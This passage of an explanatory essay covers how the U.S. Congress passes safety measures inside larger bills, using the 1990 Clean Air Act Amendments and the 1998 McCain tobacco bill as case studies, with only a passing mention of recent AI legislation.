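# Risk-reduction measures passed inside broader packages in climate and public-health law, and what they suggest for AI

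## How Congress passes safety rules as part of larger bills

The United States Congress regulates many serious dangers through bills that are mostly about something else. A risk-reduction measure is a legal provision that lowers the chance or size of a serious harm, such as an emission limit or a product-safety review. A package is one bill that joins provisions on several matters. Legislators vote on these provisions together, so a senator who wants a tax cut but dislikes an emission limit in the same package has to accept or reject both. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, for example, contained the largest federal spending on climate change up to that time, but it also dealt with drug prices and corporate taxes. Congress has passed tobacco and air pollution rules in packages too, and the sponsors of the AI bills of 2025 and 2026 have had to decide whether to do the same with their own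 risk-reduction measures.

### From committee to signature

The House of Representatives, with 435 members, and the Senate, with 100, must both approve identical text before a bill goes to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), written by the nonpartisan staff that advises Congress, notes that many bills skip or reorder the usual stages. The usual order still shows where someone can add or remove a provision.

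After a member introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to the committee that handles its subject. The House sends a bill on several subjects to several committees, each of which works on its own part, while the Senate nearly always sends it to the one committee that handles its main subject. The chair then decides whether the committee will consider the bill. Most bills are never considered, so a safety rule can fail at this stage without anyone voting against it. If the committee does take up the bill, its members hold a "markup", a meeting at which they vote on amendments, including ones that replace the whole text. If a majority then votes for the bill, it goes to the full chamber. Most of the expertise in Congress is in these committees, so a technical safety rule has its best chance of careful drafting there.

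House leaders tightly control what is added to a bill on the floor. Most bills pass under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments, and requires the support of two-thirds of those voting. A contested bill goes through the Rules Committee, where the majority party has nine seats and the minority has four. The committee writes the bill's terms of debate and lists the amendments, if any, that members may offer. It can also write the terms so that adopting them automatically changes the bill's text. House amendments must ordinarily be germane, meaning on the same subject as the text they alter, but the committee can waive that requirement.

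The Senate has no general rule that an amendment must relate to the subject of the bill, so a senator can usually offer a product-safety rule as an amendment to a bill about farming. A provision added this way to a bill on another subject is called a rider.

If the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, they either send amended texts back and forth or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group of negotiators from both chambers. Each chamber must then accept or reject the committee's text without amending it, so if the negotiators trade a measure away, its supporters cannot restore it on the floor.

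The second chamber can also replace a bill's text with text on a different topic. A recent energy-permitting law seems to have passed in a similar way. According to LegiList's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2025), an online record of the bill, Representative Lloyd Smucker introduced it as H.R. 2347 in March 2025, and it passed the Senate on November 19, 2026. But the Senate's own bill of that name, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), dates only from September 30, 2026. The later text apparently replaced the original text of H.R. 2347.

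The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the whole bill. If the president does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law anyway, as CBS News reported in *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it* in July 2026. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and rarely succeeds. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress therefore typically accommodates the president's position earlier in the process. In practice, the White House helps negotiate what a package contains.

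### The arithmetic of 60 votes

A determined majority can pass what it likes in the House but often not in the Senate, where the rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on most questions. A filibuster is any use of delay to keep a bill from coming to a vote, and cloture is the vote that ends one. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* describes the steps. Sixteen senators sign a motion to end debate. The Senate normally votes on it on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, usually 60, must agree. At most 30 more hours of consideration follow, during which senators can offer only germane amendments that they submitted before the cloture vote. The bill itself then needs only a simple majority. Opponents can usually filibuster twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself.

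Ending a filibuster on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes however many senators are present, so an absence helps the opponents as much as a vote against. Forty-one senators can stop a bill that the other 59 support. Republicans had 53 votes, seven short (Phillips, 2026, *The debate over ending the filibuster in the Senate*). After winning the November 2026 elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027, still four short. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) found the party divided over whether to change the rule. Anyone drafting a safety bill now has to assume that it will need votes from both parties.

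A pair of Senate votes in June 2026 showed how much the vote threshold matters. Republicans were passing nearly $70 billion for immigration enforcement under a budget procedure that needs no cloture vote. Bill Cassidy, a Republican, offered an amendment to restrict payouts from a Justice Department fund for people who said they were victims of political prosecution. According to Roll Call's *Immigration bill passes without curbs on ‘anti-weaponization’ fund* (2026), Cassidy spent hours in talks with the parliamentarian, the Senate's nonpartisan adviser on its rules, seeking an interpretation that would let the amendment pass by a simple majority. It ended up needing 60 votes, so it failed even though senators favored it 52–47. The bill then passed by the same margin because it needed only a simple majority.

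The 60-vote requirement in that case came from budget law, which lets a senator object to an amendment that isn't related to the bill's subject and requires three-fifths of the Senate to waive the objection. Republican leaders had already removed $1.46 billion in Justice Department money from the bill, so amendments about the department were no longer related to its subject and were easier to block.

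### Four kinds of package

A comprehensive bill combines many provisions from a single field, as the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 did for air pollution. Its sponsors can trade a strict limit in one part for a later deadline in another, and the committee that knows the field writes much of the bill. The bill gets no special procedural treatment, so it needs to win 60 Senate votes on its own.

An omnibus spending bill funds most of the federal government for a year, often with unrelated laws attached. Congress is supposed to pass 12 separate spending bills annually, but the Congressional Research Service's *Omnibus Appropriations* (2024) found that 147 of the 149 regular spending bills enacted for fiscal years 2012 through 2024 became law inside a combined measure. Eleven of the 18 combined measures also carried legislation unrelated to that year's spending. The fiscal 2023 act had so many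 extra divisions that their letters ran past Z to MM. Legislators attach other laws to an omnibus because it is a must-pass bill, one whose failure would have consequences few of them accept, in this case a shutdown of federal agencies. The annual defense authorization has a similar standing. But provisions added to an omnibus can still be removed before it passes. An earlier Congressional Research Service survey (2009) listed dozens of major non-spending provisions that became law in 13 omnibus acts, and more than a dozen others that negotiators had dropped from three of them.

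Budget reconciliation lets the Senate change spending, taxes and the debt limit by simple majority, after at most 20 hours of debate. The Byrd rule forbids provisions that are not essentially budgetary, and any senator can have one struck out unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

Committees prompted the prohibition by adding unrelated items to reconciliation bills once they saw that nobody could filibuster these bills, and in 1985 Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 such items in a single bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025). Reconciliation remains an effective way to pass provisions that qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) counts 29 reconciliation bills since 1980, of which 24 became law, four were vetoed and one failed in the Senate. That rate slightly overstates the procedure's success, since a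 majority that cannot agree may never produce a bill to count. Bills can also pass by the narrowest possible margin. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2025) records a 50–50 tie on that year's tax and spending bill, which the vice president broke in favor.

The last kind is a bill that its sponsors promote mainly for another aim. This kind is defined by the argument made for the bill, so it overlaps with the other three; the Inflation Reduction Act was also a reconciliation bill. The permitting law of 2026 is a recent example of the technique, though its purpose is to speed up energy projects, not to reduce a risk. Its title mentions neither energy nor permits. The White House's *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law* (2026) puts faster permits first in its summary, followed immediately by lower costs and more jobs.

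### Money, commands and authority

To cut carbon dioxide emissions from power plants, Congress can fund cleaner plants through grants or tax credits, set an emissions limit and fine owners who exceed it, or authorize an agency to study the matter and set the limit. All three may aim for the same reduction, but their chances of passing as part of a larger bill differ greatly.

Spending provisions fit in almost any bill, and they are the natural content of a reconciliation bill. A command to private companies generally does not fit in reconciliation because it doesn't change what the government spends or collects, apart from occasional fines, which would probably count as incidental. A grant of authority alone generally does not fit either, although money for the agency to carry out its existing duties may. Sponsors can sometimes get around this by replacing a command with a fee that raises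 revenue, such as a fee on emissions, or by making compliance a condition of receiving a subsidy. Under the usual test, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, such a condition has a case for staying in the bill if deleting it would change the estimated spending or revenue. Comprehensive and omnibus bills can include spending, commands and grants of authority, provided that 60 senators allow it.

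The forms also differ in durability, meaning whether a measure still has legal force, money and enforcement years later. Money that Congress grants year by year stops when a later Congress declines to renew it. A command remains law until another law repeals it, though it does little if nobody enforces it. Authority depends on an agency having the staff and the will to use it, and on courts reading the grant as broadly as the agency does. A measure's durability therefore depends partly on its form, which sponsors may have chosen only to satisfy a budget rule.

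### Why sponsors package, and what it costs them

Sponsors usually attach a safety measure to a larger bill to gain votes. A measure with 52 supporters in the Senate is eight short of cloture. If its sponsors combine it with highway money that ten of its opponents badly want, it may reach 62. But if five of the original 52 object to the highway money strongly enough to leave, the total is 57 and the whole bill fails. Sponsors have to guess in advance how many votes a package will gain and lose. The permitting law passed the Senate with little to spare, 62–33 (Bommarito Consulting, *BAAJA Passes the Senate, 62–33*, 2026). *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate* (Huntington, 2026) reported that Native American tribes protested the law for stripping out requirements to consult them.

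A deadline also helps a provision pass. When government funding is about to lapse, a legislator who dislikes one provision has to weigh it against a shutdown, and usually lets it go. Haste also reduces scrutiny. Of the 147 spending bills that passed inside omnibus measures from fiscal 2012 to 2024, the Congressional Research Service found that the full Senate had previously passed only 17, although committees had looked at far more of them. These figures cover only the spending bills, so they don't show how closely anyone had examined the unrelated laws attached to them.

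Sponsors win the extra votes partly by changing the bill. The Congressional Research Service observes that even the prospect of a filibuster can lead a bill's proponents to accept changes they do not support. A safety measure may end up with a higher threshold, a later start date or an exemption for the firms whose senators supply the last few votes.

The parts of a package pass or fail together, so an unpopular part can hold up the rest. In the immigration bill of June 2026, this happened with $1 billion for White House security, including for a new ballroom, and with the $1.8 billion compensation fund. Republicans scrapped both, Superville and Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda*, and the House then passed the rest by 214–212. If one member had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the bill would have failed. The Senate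 majority leader, John Thune, had also warned that adding an amendment on the fund would be a problem in the House and probably with the president. An amendment that loses a bill votes it would otherwise have is called a killer amendment, whether or not its author intended that effect. A safety measure added to another package can have the same effect, which gives the bill's managers good reason to drop it.

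### Five questions for each case

The climate and public-health laws from 1990 onward differ in subject, size and luck. Five questions make them comparable:

1. What carried the measure? The answer names the kind of package and the part of it that legislators wanted, or feared to lose, enough to vote for the whole.
2. Who paid for it? Taxpayers, a regulated industry and the beneficiaries of some other program that Congress cut are the usual candidates, and those who pay tend to organize against the measure.
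3. Who could have removed it? This may be a committee chair, a conference negotiator, the parliamentarian, 41 senators or the president, and in a closely divided Senate it may be one senator.
4. What wording did the sponsors give up? The comparison runs from the text they first proposed to the text that became law.
5. What remains in force? A measure can still be law after its money has run out or its enforcement has stopped, so the answer has to cover all three.

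## The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments

In 1990 Congress made the first major revision in 13 years to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The Clean Air Act Amendments were one bill with separate titles (chapters) on urban smog, vehicle emissions, toxic air pollutants, acid rain, permits for factories and power plants, and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Senate passed its version 89–11 on April 3, and the House passed its own 401–21 on May 23. A conference committee merged the two between July and October. The House approved the merged bill 401–25 and the Senate approved it 89–10, according to the chronology that the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued when President George H. W. Bush signed the law on November 15 (EPA 1990).

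The law passed by wide margins, but earlier that year the Senate majority leader, George Mitchell, had doubted that the bill then before the Senate would get even 50 votes.

### A decade of blocked bills

Acid rain caused much of the trouble. Coal-burning power plants emit sulfur dioxide, which turns into acid in the atmosphere and falls downwind in rain and snow. Earlier air-quality rules had made this worse, because utilities kept the air near their plants clean by building more than 400 tall smokestacks, which spread the gas over longer distances (Schmalensee and Stavins 2012, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*). Much of the high-sulfur coal came from Appalachia and the Midwest, and much of the damage was in the Northeast. One senator summarized the situation as "Bob Byrd's coal is killing George Mitchell's trees" (Bangor Daily News, *Mitchell wins close battle*).

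Mitchell, a Democrat from Maine, introduced his first acid-rain bill in 1981. The Senate environment committee approved acid-rain legislation in 1982, 1984 and 1987, but the full Senate never voted on it, according to Bosse's study *George J. Mitchell* (2018), which draws on the journalist Richard Cohen's book *Washington at Work*. Officials in the Reagan administration argued that the science was unsettled and the cost too high. From 1987 the Democratic majority leader, Robert Byrd, was also an obstacle. He represented West Virginia, where thousands of people mined high-sulfur coal, and he controlled which bills came to the floor. He never called up the 1987 bill, although the committee had approved it 14–2. That bill already combined measures on acid rain, smog and toxic pollutants, so packaging them together was not enough to pass them.

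Byrd then stepped down as leader, and Senate Democrats elected Mitchell to replace him in November 1988. Bush, who had campaigned on cleaner air, became president in January 1989 and announced a clean air bill that June. Mitchell (2010), in *Interview with George Mitchell (3) by Andrea L’Hommedieu*, recalled that people immediately stopped asking whether there would be a bill and began arguing about what would be in it.

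The Senate committee used parts of four existing bills to write one stricter than Bush's, and approved it 15–1 in November 1989. That vote was a poor guide to the bill's support in the full Senate. Bosse notes that five of the committee's members came from New England and only one from a coal state. Members expected to make concessions later.

### The deal in Mitchell's office

Mitchell opened floor debate on January 23, 1990. Bush had already threatened to veto the bill because of its cost, and its opponents could filibuster. Environmental groups told Mitchell that 60 senators would vote for cloture if he had the courage to force a vote, and gave him a list of names. One was John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican who was then sitting in Mitchell's other conference room. Mitchell went back in and asked him, and Heinz replied that he would never vote for cloture on the bill with its current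 coal provisions. Mitchell believed that at least a dozen names on the list were wrong.

On February 1 Mitchell withdrew the bill from the floor and began a month of closed talks with White House officials. Any senator could attend, and more than half did at some point, most of them to settle a single matter that affected their state. Environmental groups were not included, and they disliked the outcome. The League of Conservation Voters, a campaign group, complained in *Controlling Smog* (1990) that the negotiators had dropped EPA's duty to write a smog plan for any state that failed to produce one. The negotiators had also delayed the first round of stricter car standards and made the second conditional, according to the League's *Clean Cars and Clean Fuel* (1990). The sponsors answered that the compromise was still much stronger than Bush's original proposal.

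The two sides also agreed that once the bill returned to the floor, they would jointly oppose any amendment that threatened the deal, including ones they liked. Joe Lieberman, one of the "Group of 15" senators who negotiated it, argued in Roll Call's *When amendments ruled the Senate* (2022) that the agreement would have fallen apart if its members had been free to vote for everything they wanted. So Mitchell spoke against amendments from Al Gore, John Kerry and Tom Harkin that he privately thought sensible. The Senate voted 52–46 to kill an attempt to restore the car and smog rules, and 53–46 to kill another on smog.

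Mitchell later told the Bangor Daily News (*Political conflict in the air*) that only one amendment had passed, on ethanol, but he misremembered. *Legislative History of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990* (Garrett and Winner, 1992) lists 111 amendments that the Senate adopted. Many of them called for studies, created research centers or exempted particular businesses, such as farmers who store ammonia. The leaders evidently let through amendments that did not disturb the main bargain. They also lost some votes. On March 27 they failed, 47–50, to kill an amendment that would have shielded companies with permits from further cleanup requirements, according to LCV's *Permits and Enforcement and Citizen Suit Provisions* (1990). That amendment is not among the 111 that Garrett and Winner list.

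Mitchell offered to extend the pact to the House and the conference committee. The White House refused because it expected the House to weaken the bill. John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, represented a Michigan district with many car workers and had long defended the industry. But Dingell wanted a law, and his committee approved a strong bill 42–1. The conference committee then adopted the House's smog title and most of its tailpipe standards. By Mitchell's account, the final law was stronger than the Senate's compromise, so the White House would have done better to accept his offer.

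### Byrd's amendment for coal miners

Byrd had promised not to filibuster, but he wanted compensation for miners who would lose their jobs when utilities stopped buying high-sulfur coal. EPA expected 3,000 to 5,000 miners to lose their jobs this way. His first plan would have cost $1.37 billion by one estimate. He cut it to $700 million and then to $500 million, which would cover up to three years of benefits and retraining for miners and smaller benefits for other workers. The White House still objected to the cost, and Mitchell and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, called the plan unfair to people who lost jobs in other industries. Early in March the leaders put off the vote, and the Roanoke Times' *Aid to Coal Miners Snags Clean-Air Bill* (1990) reported speculation that Mitchell did not have the votes.

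The Senate rejected the amendment 50–49 on March 29. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Kills Obstacle to Clean Air Bill Passage* (1990) reported that two senators changed sides during the roll call. Joe Biden did so after leaving the floor to take a telephone call from the White House chief of staff, John Sununu, who guaranteed that Bush would veto the bill if Byrd won. Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican and the bill's fiercest opponent, first voted with Byrd but switched after his party's leaders took him aside. Symms's first vote makes sense if he saw the aid as a killer amendment. One Democrat, J. Bennett Johnston, missed the vote because bad weather had delayed his flight, but his support would have given Byrd only a tie, which also defeats an amendment.

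The pact survived mainly because Republicans kept to it. Dole delivered 34 Republican votes against Byrd, while Mitchell held only 16 Democrats and lost 38. Mitchell recalled that no other senator would speak against Byrd, who chaired the committee that controls federal spending.

In May the House added its own program for workers who lost jobs because of the law. It authorized $250 million over five years, half of what Byrd had asked for. Byrd's amendment had put the whole bill at risk in March, but the conference committee kept a version of the House program, which passed almost unnoticed in October, and Bush signed it. The veto threat may therefore have been partly a bluff, or the lower cost may have made the difference.

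### How allowance trading works

The acid-rain title introduced a method that no one had tried on this scale. Until then, regulators had usually set the same limit for every plant of a given type or told owners which equipment to install. The government instead gives each power plant allowances, each permitting one ton of sulfur dioxide. The owner must hold an allowance for every ton the plant emits and pays a fine of $2,000 for each ton without one. Owners can sell spare allowances or save them for later years.

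Suppose two plants each emit 20,000 tons a year, and the government wants to cut the total from 40,000 tons to 30,000. It gives each plant 15,000 allowances. Plant A can switch to cleaner coal for $200 per ton of sulfur dioxide avoided. Plant B is older and would have to spend $600 per ton. If A cuts 10,000 tons instead of the required 5,000, it can sell its 5,000 spare allowances to B for, say, $400 each.

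| | Both plants cut equally | Plants trade |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | Cuts 5,000 tons for $1 million | Cuts 10,000 tons for $2 million and receives $2 million from B |
| Plant B | Cuts 5,000 tons for $3 million | Cuts nothing and pays A $2 million |
| Total emissions | 30,000 tons | 30,000 tons |
| Total spent on cleanup | $4 million | $2 million |

Each owner is $1 million better off than under equal cuts, and the air is just as clean overall. Any price between $200 and $600 would leave both better off.

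The law's goal was to cut annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. The first phase, from 1995 to 1999, covered the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units, almost all of them east of the Mississippi. The second phase, which began in 2000, capped emissions from about 3,200 units, nearly every fossil-fueled plant in the continental United States, at 8.95 million tons a year. Schmalensee and Stavins note that nobody had credible estimates of the benefits of cuts of different sizes when Congress chose the target. The drafters picked roughly the point beyond which further cuts would become much more expensive, and wanted a cut large enough to satisfy environmental groups and fulfill Bush's campaign promise.

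Free allowances were also useful in bargaining. As long as the total stays fixed, giving one utility more allowances saves it money without adding pollution, because other plants receive fewer. On April 3, the day of final passage, the Senate adopted a bundle of changes on Mitchell's behalf that gave extra allowances to certain Ohio utilities, utilities in Florida, one utility each in Michigan and Wisconsin, and small municipal utilities. An earlier amendment had moved a cutoff date by a year to help two Wisconsin utilities. The conference committee gave out more allowances.

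It is hard to establish how many coal-state votes the allowances won. Heinz, who had refused to support cloture on the committee's bill, voted for the compromise. But all five Democrats who voted no came from states that mine high-sulfur coal: Byrd and Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, Paul Simon and Alan Dixon of Illinois, and John Glenn of Ohio. Extra allowances lower a utility's costs and its customers' bills, but they do little for a miner if the utility switches to coal from Wyoming. To help the mines, the law encouraged early use of scrubbers, devices that remove sulfur from the exhaust so a plant can keep burning high-sulfur coal. Schmalensee and Stavins list that concession among the likely reasons the program cost more than it had to.

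### The ozone title

Ozone near the ground is a main component of smog, but the ozone layer high in the atmosphere blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, the United States and other countries agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, and of related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Bush's 1989 bill had no title on protecting the layer. The Senate committee copied one into its package from a separate bill that John Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican, had introduced in March 1989. The House added similar provisions on the floor. Both chambers roughly followed the phaseout schedule in the revised treaty, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

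Congress wrote a treaty's phaseout into domestic law in a bill that most members thought was about smog and acid rain. The conference committee combined the Senate's list of chemicals and recycling rules with the House's reporting rules, and compromised on the deadlines. The Senate had struck out $75 million to persuade other countries to join the treaty, and made exceptions for halons, a class of firefighting chemicals, in aviation and in Alaskan oil and gas production. Otherwise the ozone title attracted little of the conflict that surrounded the rest of the bill. Garrett and Winner list tailpipe standards, the remaining risk from toxic pollutants and sulfur dioxide from power plants as contentious issues in the January debate, but not the ozone layer. The treaty had already settled much of what legislators would otherwise have had to argue about. Thirty years later Congress used another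 package, a year-end spending bill, to phase down the gases that had replaced chlorofluorocarbons.

### Results and costs

Sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Emissions fell below the cap in 2007 and reached 5.1 million tons in 2010, and nearly every owner complied. These figures come from Schmalensee and Stavins, who judge the program a success. EPA's 1990 statement lists Schmalensee among the officials who worked on Bush's proposal, so he is not neutral, but the emissions data come from the government.

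Estimates put the acid-rain program's cost at $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year, substantially less than forecasters had expected, and suggested that trading saved 15 to 90 percent compared with various conventional rules. The best-known forecasts from the time can't be compared directly with the program's cost, because they covered whole bills and the program was only one title. The administration expected the Senate's version to cost $20 billion a year on top of the $33 billion that the country already spent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senate Passes Clean Air Act Amendments* (1990). In 1988 the Business Roundtable, a group of large companies, had estimated that the legislation then under discussion would cost $32 billion to $73 billion.

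The trading program produced about two-thirds of the early emissions reductions, and cheaper rail freight produced the rest. Congress had deregulated railroad rates by 1980, and the price of hauling low-sulfur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Some utilities would have switched to this coal without any new law. The benefits also differed from what Congress had expected. Lakes and forests recovered slowly, and more than 95 percent of the estimated benefit came from better human health.

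The cap on emissions lasted longer than the market in allowances. Congress had fixed the cap in the statute and given EPA no power to lower it when evidence of the health effects grew. In 2005 the agency tried to tighten the cap by regulation. A federal court ruled against the regulation in July 2008, and the price of an allowance dropped from $315 to $115 that day. EPA then replaced the regulation with state-by-state limits that left little room for trading, and at the 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents.

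### Why it passed in 1990 and not in 1987

The bill that failed in 1987 addressed many of the same issues as the 1990 amendments, came from the same committee and faced opposition from the same coal states. Something that changed after 1987 must therefore explain why the amendments passed.

Visible damage had not changed much. The Maine Monitor's *Maine roots of modern environmental policy* reports an estimate that half the red spruce at high elevations in the Adirondacks and Green Mountains died back during the 1970s and 1980s. Smog had hung over the big cities for longer than that. Damage that voters could see helps explain why Mitchell kept introducing bills, but it was there throughout the deadlock.

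The falling cost of cleanup explains the program's results better than it explains the votes in Congress. Low-sulfur coal was becoming more affordable by 1990, and emissions from the plants the program would cover had been falling since 1985. This seems to have reassured few senators, since they spent most of the January debate on costs and Bush threatened a veto over them. The promise that trading would hold costs down probably helped the bill pass, because it gave a Republican president a way to support a large cut in pollution.

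Polarization had not changed much since 1987 either, but its low level helps explain the size of the majorities. The Senate bill won the votes of 39 of 45 Republicans and 50 of 55 Democrats (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 55*). Environmental fights then divided regions more than parties, so a concession to one state could win votes from both parties. In 2009, only 4 percent of House Republicans voted for a trading system for carbon dioxide. In *Clean Air Act author on Trump’s EPA* (Guillén, 2026), former Senate aide Tom Jorling says that Republicans led the early work on clean air and now lead the opposition to it.

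The remaining explanations are the new president and the new majority leader, who arrived so close together that their effects cannot be separated by timing. Mitchell gave Bush much of the credit for the cooperation of those years in an interview that KCBX broadcast on the day of Bush's funeral. The vote on Byrd's amendment supports his account, since two-thirds of the votes that saved the deal were Republican. But Bush could not have made Byrd schedule a bill that Byrd had kept off the floor for years. Both changes were probably necessary, but the bill still lacked 60 votes until the negotiators weakened the committee's text.

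Mitchell was less sure about the package itself. He later told the Bangor Daily News that the bill had covered so much that it gave opponents many targets, and that a narrower one might have passed more easily. That may be true of the smog and vehicle titles, which drew some of the hardest fights. But the ozone title passed with little debate of its own while senators argued about coal and cars.

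## The 1998 McCain tobacco bill

Mitchell's complaint that a broad bill gives opponents many targets applies even more strongly to the tobacco bill the Senate debated eight years later. On April 1, 1998, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 19–1 for S. 1415, a comprehensive anti-smoking bill sponsored by the committee's chairman, Arizona Republican John McCain. Eleven weeks later the bill died on the Senate floor, even though 57 senators had just voted to move it toward passage. By then senators had attached money to fight illegal drugs, a tax cut and a cap on lawyers' fees.

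### The 1997 settlement

The bill grew out of a national settlement with the cigarette industry, which a group of state attorneys general and private lawyers announced on June 20, 1997. Starting in 1994, 41 states and Puerto Rico had sued the companies to recover what they had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Under the settlement, according to *Tobacco Legislation in the 105th Congress* (Redhead and Austin-Lane 1998), the companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, submit to regulation by the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and pay fines if smoking by minors did not fall far enough. In return, they would be free of the state suits and of class actions, present and future, with a yearly cap on damages in the remaining individual cases.

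The deal could take effect only if Congress passed a law, but the First Amendment restricts what Congress can do about advertising. The negotiators therefore had the companies agree to sign contracts giving up some of their right to advertise. The strictest advertising limits depended on the companies' consent, which they said they would give only if they got protection from lawsuits.

Many health advocates distrusted such bargains. *Compromise or Capitulation* recounts that in 1965 Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs but barred states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising. Tobacco companies later used the labels as a defense in court.

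Support for the 1997 terms weakened over the following months. President Bill Clinton did not endorse them, and a Minnesota court case revealed damaging company documents, which encouraged legislators to ask for more. Clinton then surprised Republicans by proposing to spend tobacco revenue on various domestic programs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*.

### What the bill contained

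McCain's first draft, from November 1997, copied the settlement. The Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, then asked McCain to get a bill through the Commerce Committee. After the committee vote, McCain's staff and the White House rewrote the text again. The version that reached the floor on May 18 was much harder on the companies than the settlement they had accepted.

| | 1997 settlement | S. 1415 on reaching the floor |
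|---|---|---|
| Payments over 25 years | $368.5 billion | About $516 billion |
| Price rise per pack | About 62 cents | About $1.10 |
| Target for cutting youth smoking | 60 percent in ten years | 60 percent in ten years |
| Largest yearly fine for missing it | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| State lawsuits | Ended | Each state could settle or keep suing |
| Yearly limit on damages | One-third of that year's payment | $8 billion |

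The bill gave the FDA authority over the sale, content and advertising of tobacco products, though Congress would review any attempt to ban them or eliminate nicotine. It banned outdoor and internet advertising, the use of people or cartoons in advertisements, and cigarette vending machines. It also restricted smoking in public buildings.

The payments would go into a trust fund, with 40 percent for the states, 22 percent for antismoking and other public health programs, 22 percent for health research and 16 percent for tobacco farmers during the first ten years. Senators from tobacco states could not agree on how to help the farmers, so the bill contained two incompatible plans. One kept the federal program that supported tobacco prices for most growers, and the other abolished it and bought the farmers out. The Senate Finance Committee had also added a section on insurance coverage for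 mastectomies. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *S. 1415 -- The National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998) noted that the Congressional Budget Office had not yet estimated the cost of any of these provisions when debate began.

### Why the companies withdrew

On April 8, a week after the committee vote, the chairman of the cigarette maker RJR Nabisco announced that the company was leaving the talks with Congress and predicted that the industry would kill the bill, the World Socialist Web Site (1998) reported. The other companies also left, saying the bill would bankrupt them. McCain was asking them to pay about 40 percent more than in 1997 for much weaker protection from lawsuits.

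The tobacco companies then paid for a national advertising campaign that presented the bill as a huge tax increase and an expansion of government. Oncology News International's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* put the cost at $40 million. The Christian Science Monitor put it at $50 million, five times what it said insurers had spent on their advertisements against Clinton's health plan. McCain had heard it was $100 million.

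Opponents in the Senate made the same case. Phil Gramm, a Texas Republican, pointed out that the bill required companies to pass the cost on to smokers. He said that people earning under $15,000 a year would pay 34 percent of it, and that a pack-a-day smoker would pay an extra $1,015 a year, according to the Congressional Record (1998). The $1,015 figure is based on a price rise of $2.78 a pack, two and a half times the usual estimate. In response to the charge that the bill would hurt poor people, Kent Conrad, a North Dakota Democrat, called smoking itself a huge tax on them. He said that over a lifetime, an average pack-a-day smoker spent more than $25,000 on cigarettes and had another $20,000 in medical costs.

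### Four weeks of amendments

At first the bill's managers could defeat amendments from both sides. On May 19 the Senate voted 58–39 to reject a limit on the fees of lawyers who sued tobacco companies, according to the Seattle Times' *Senate Rejects Cap On Lawyer Fees In Tobacco Bill* (1998). The next day it rejected an amendment from John Ashcroft, a conservative Republican, to remove the tax provisions, and one from Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, to change the industry's payments.

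The bill's managers lost control of it on May 21. Judd Gregg, a New Hampshire Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, proposed to delete the tobacco companies' protection from lawsuits. Gregg argued that there was no longer any reason for it. "The devil walked away from the table," he said, and Congress was now chasing after him (Media Awareness Project's *Anti-Smoking Bill Hits Snag In Senate*). McCain and Clinton wanted to keep the protection, but a motion to kill the amendment failed, 37–61.

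California Healthline's *TOBACCO*, a digest of newspaper reports, describes the 61 senators who voted against the cap as an alliance of those who wanted the toughest possible bill and those who wanted no bill. The total overstates the opposition to the cap, because several senators switched sides once they saw that the cap would lose. Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the vote a major victory for public health. But Scott Ballin of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids warned that senators who had now shown they were tough on the industry might feel safe killing the whole bill later.

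The Senate seems never to have formally adopted the Gregg–Leahy amendment, although the Christian Science Monitor later reported that the liability limits were gone. The amendment was still pending on June 5. In August, Redhead and Austin-Lane did not count it among the seven amendments that had passed, and they still listed the $8 billion cap as part of the bill. The May vote showed, however, that the cap no longer had majority support.

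The Senate then added to the bill. Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, got the target for reducing youth smoking raised to 67 percent and the maximum fine raised to $7 billion a year. On June 9 the Senate voted 52–46 for an amendment by two Republicans, Paul Coverdell and Larry Craig, that took $3 billion of the tobacco money to fight illegal drugs and banned federal funding of needle exchanges. Coverdell argued in the Congressional Record's *National Tobacco Policy and Youth Smoking Reduction Act* (1998) that a bill about teenage addiction could not ignore drugs, which he considered the bigger problem. A milder Democratic version lost 45–53.

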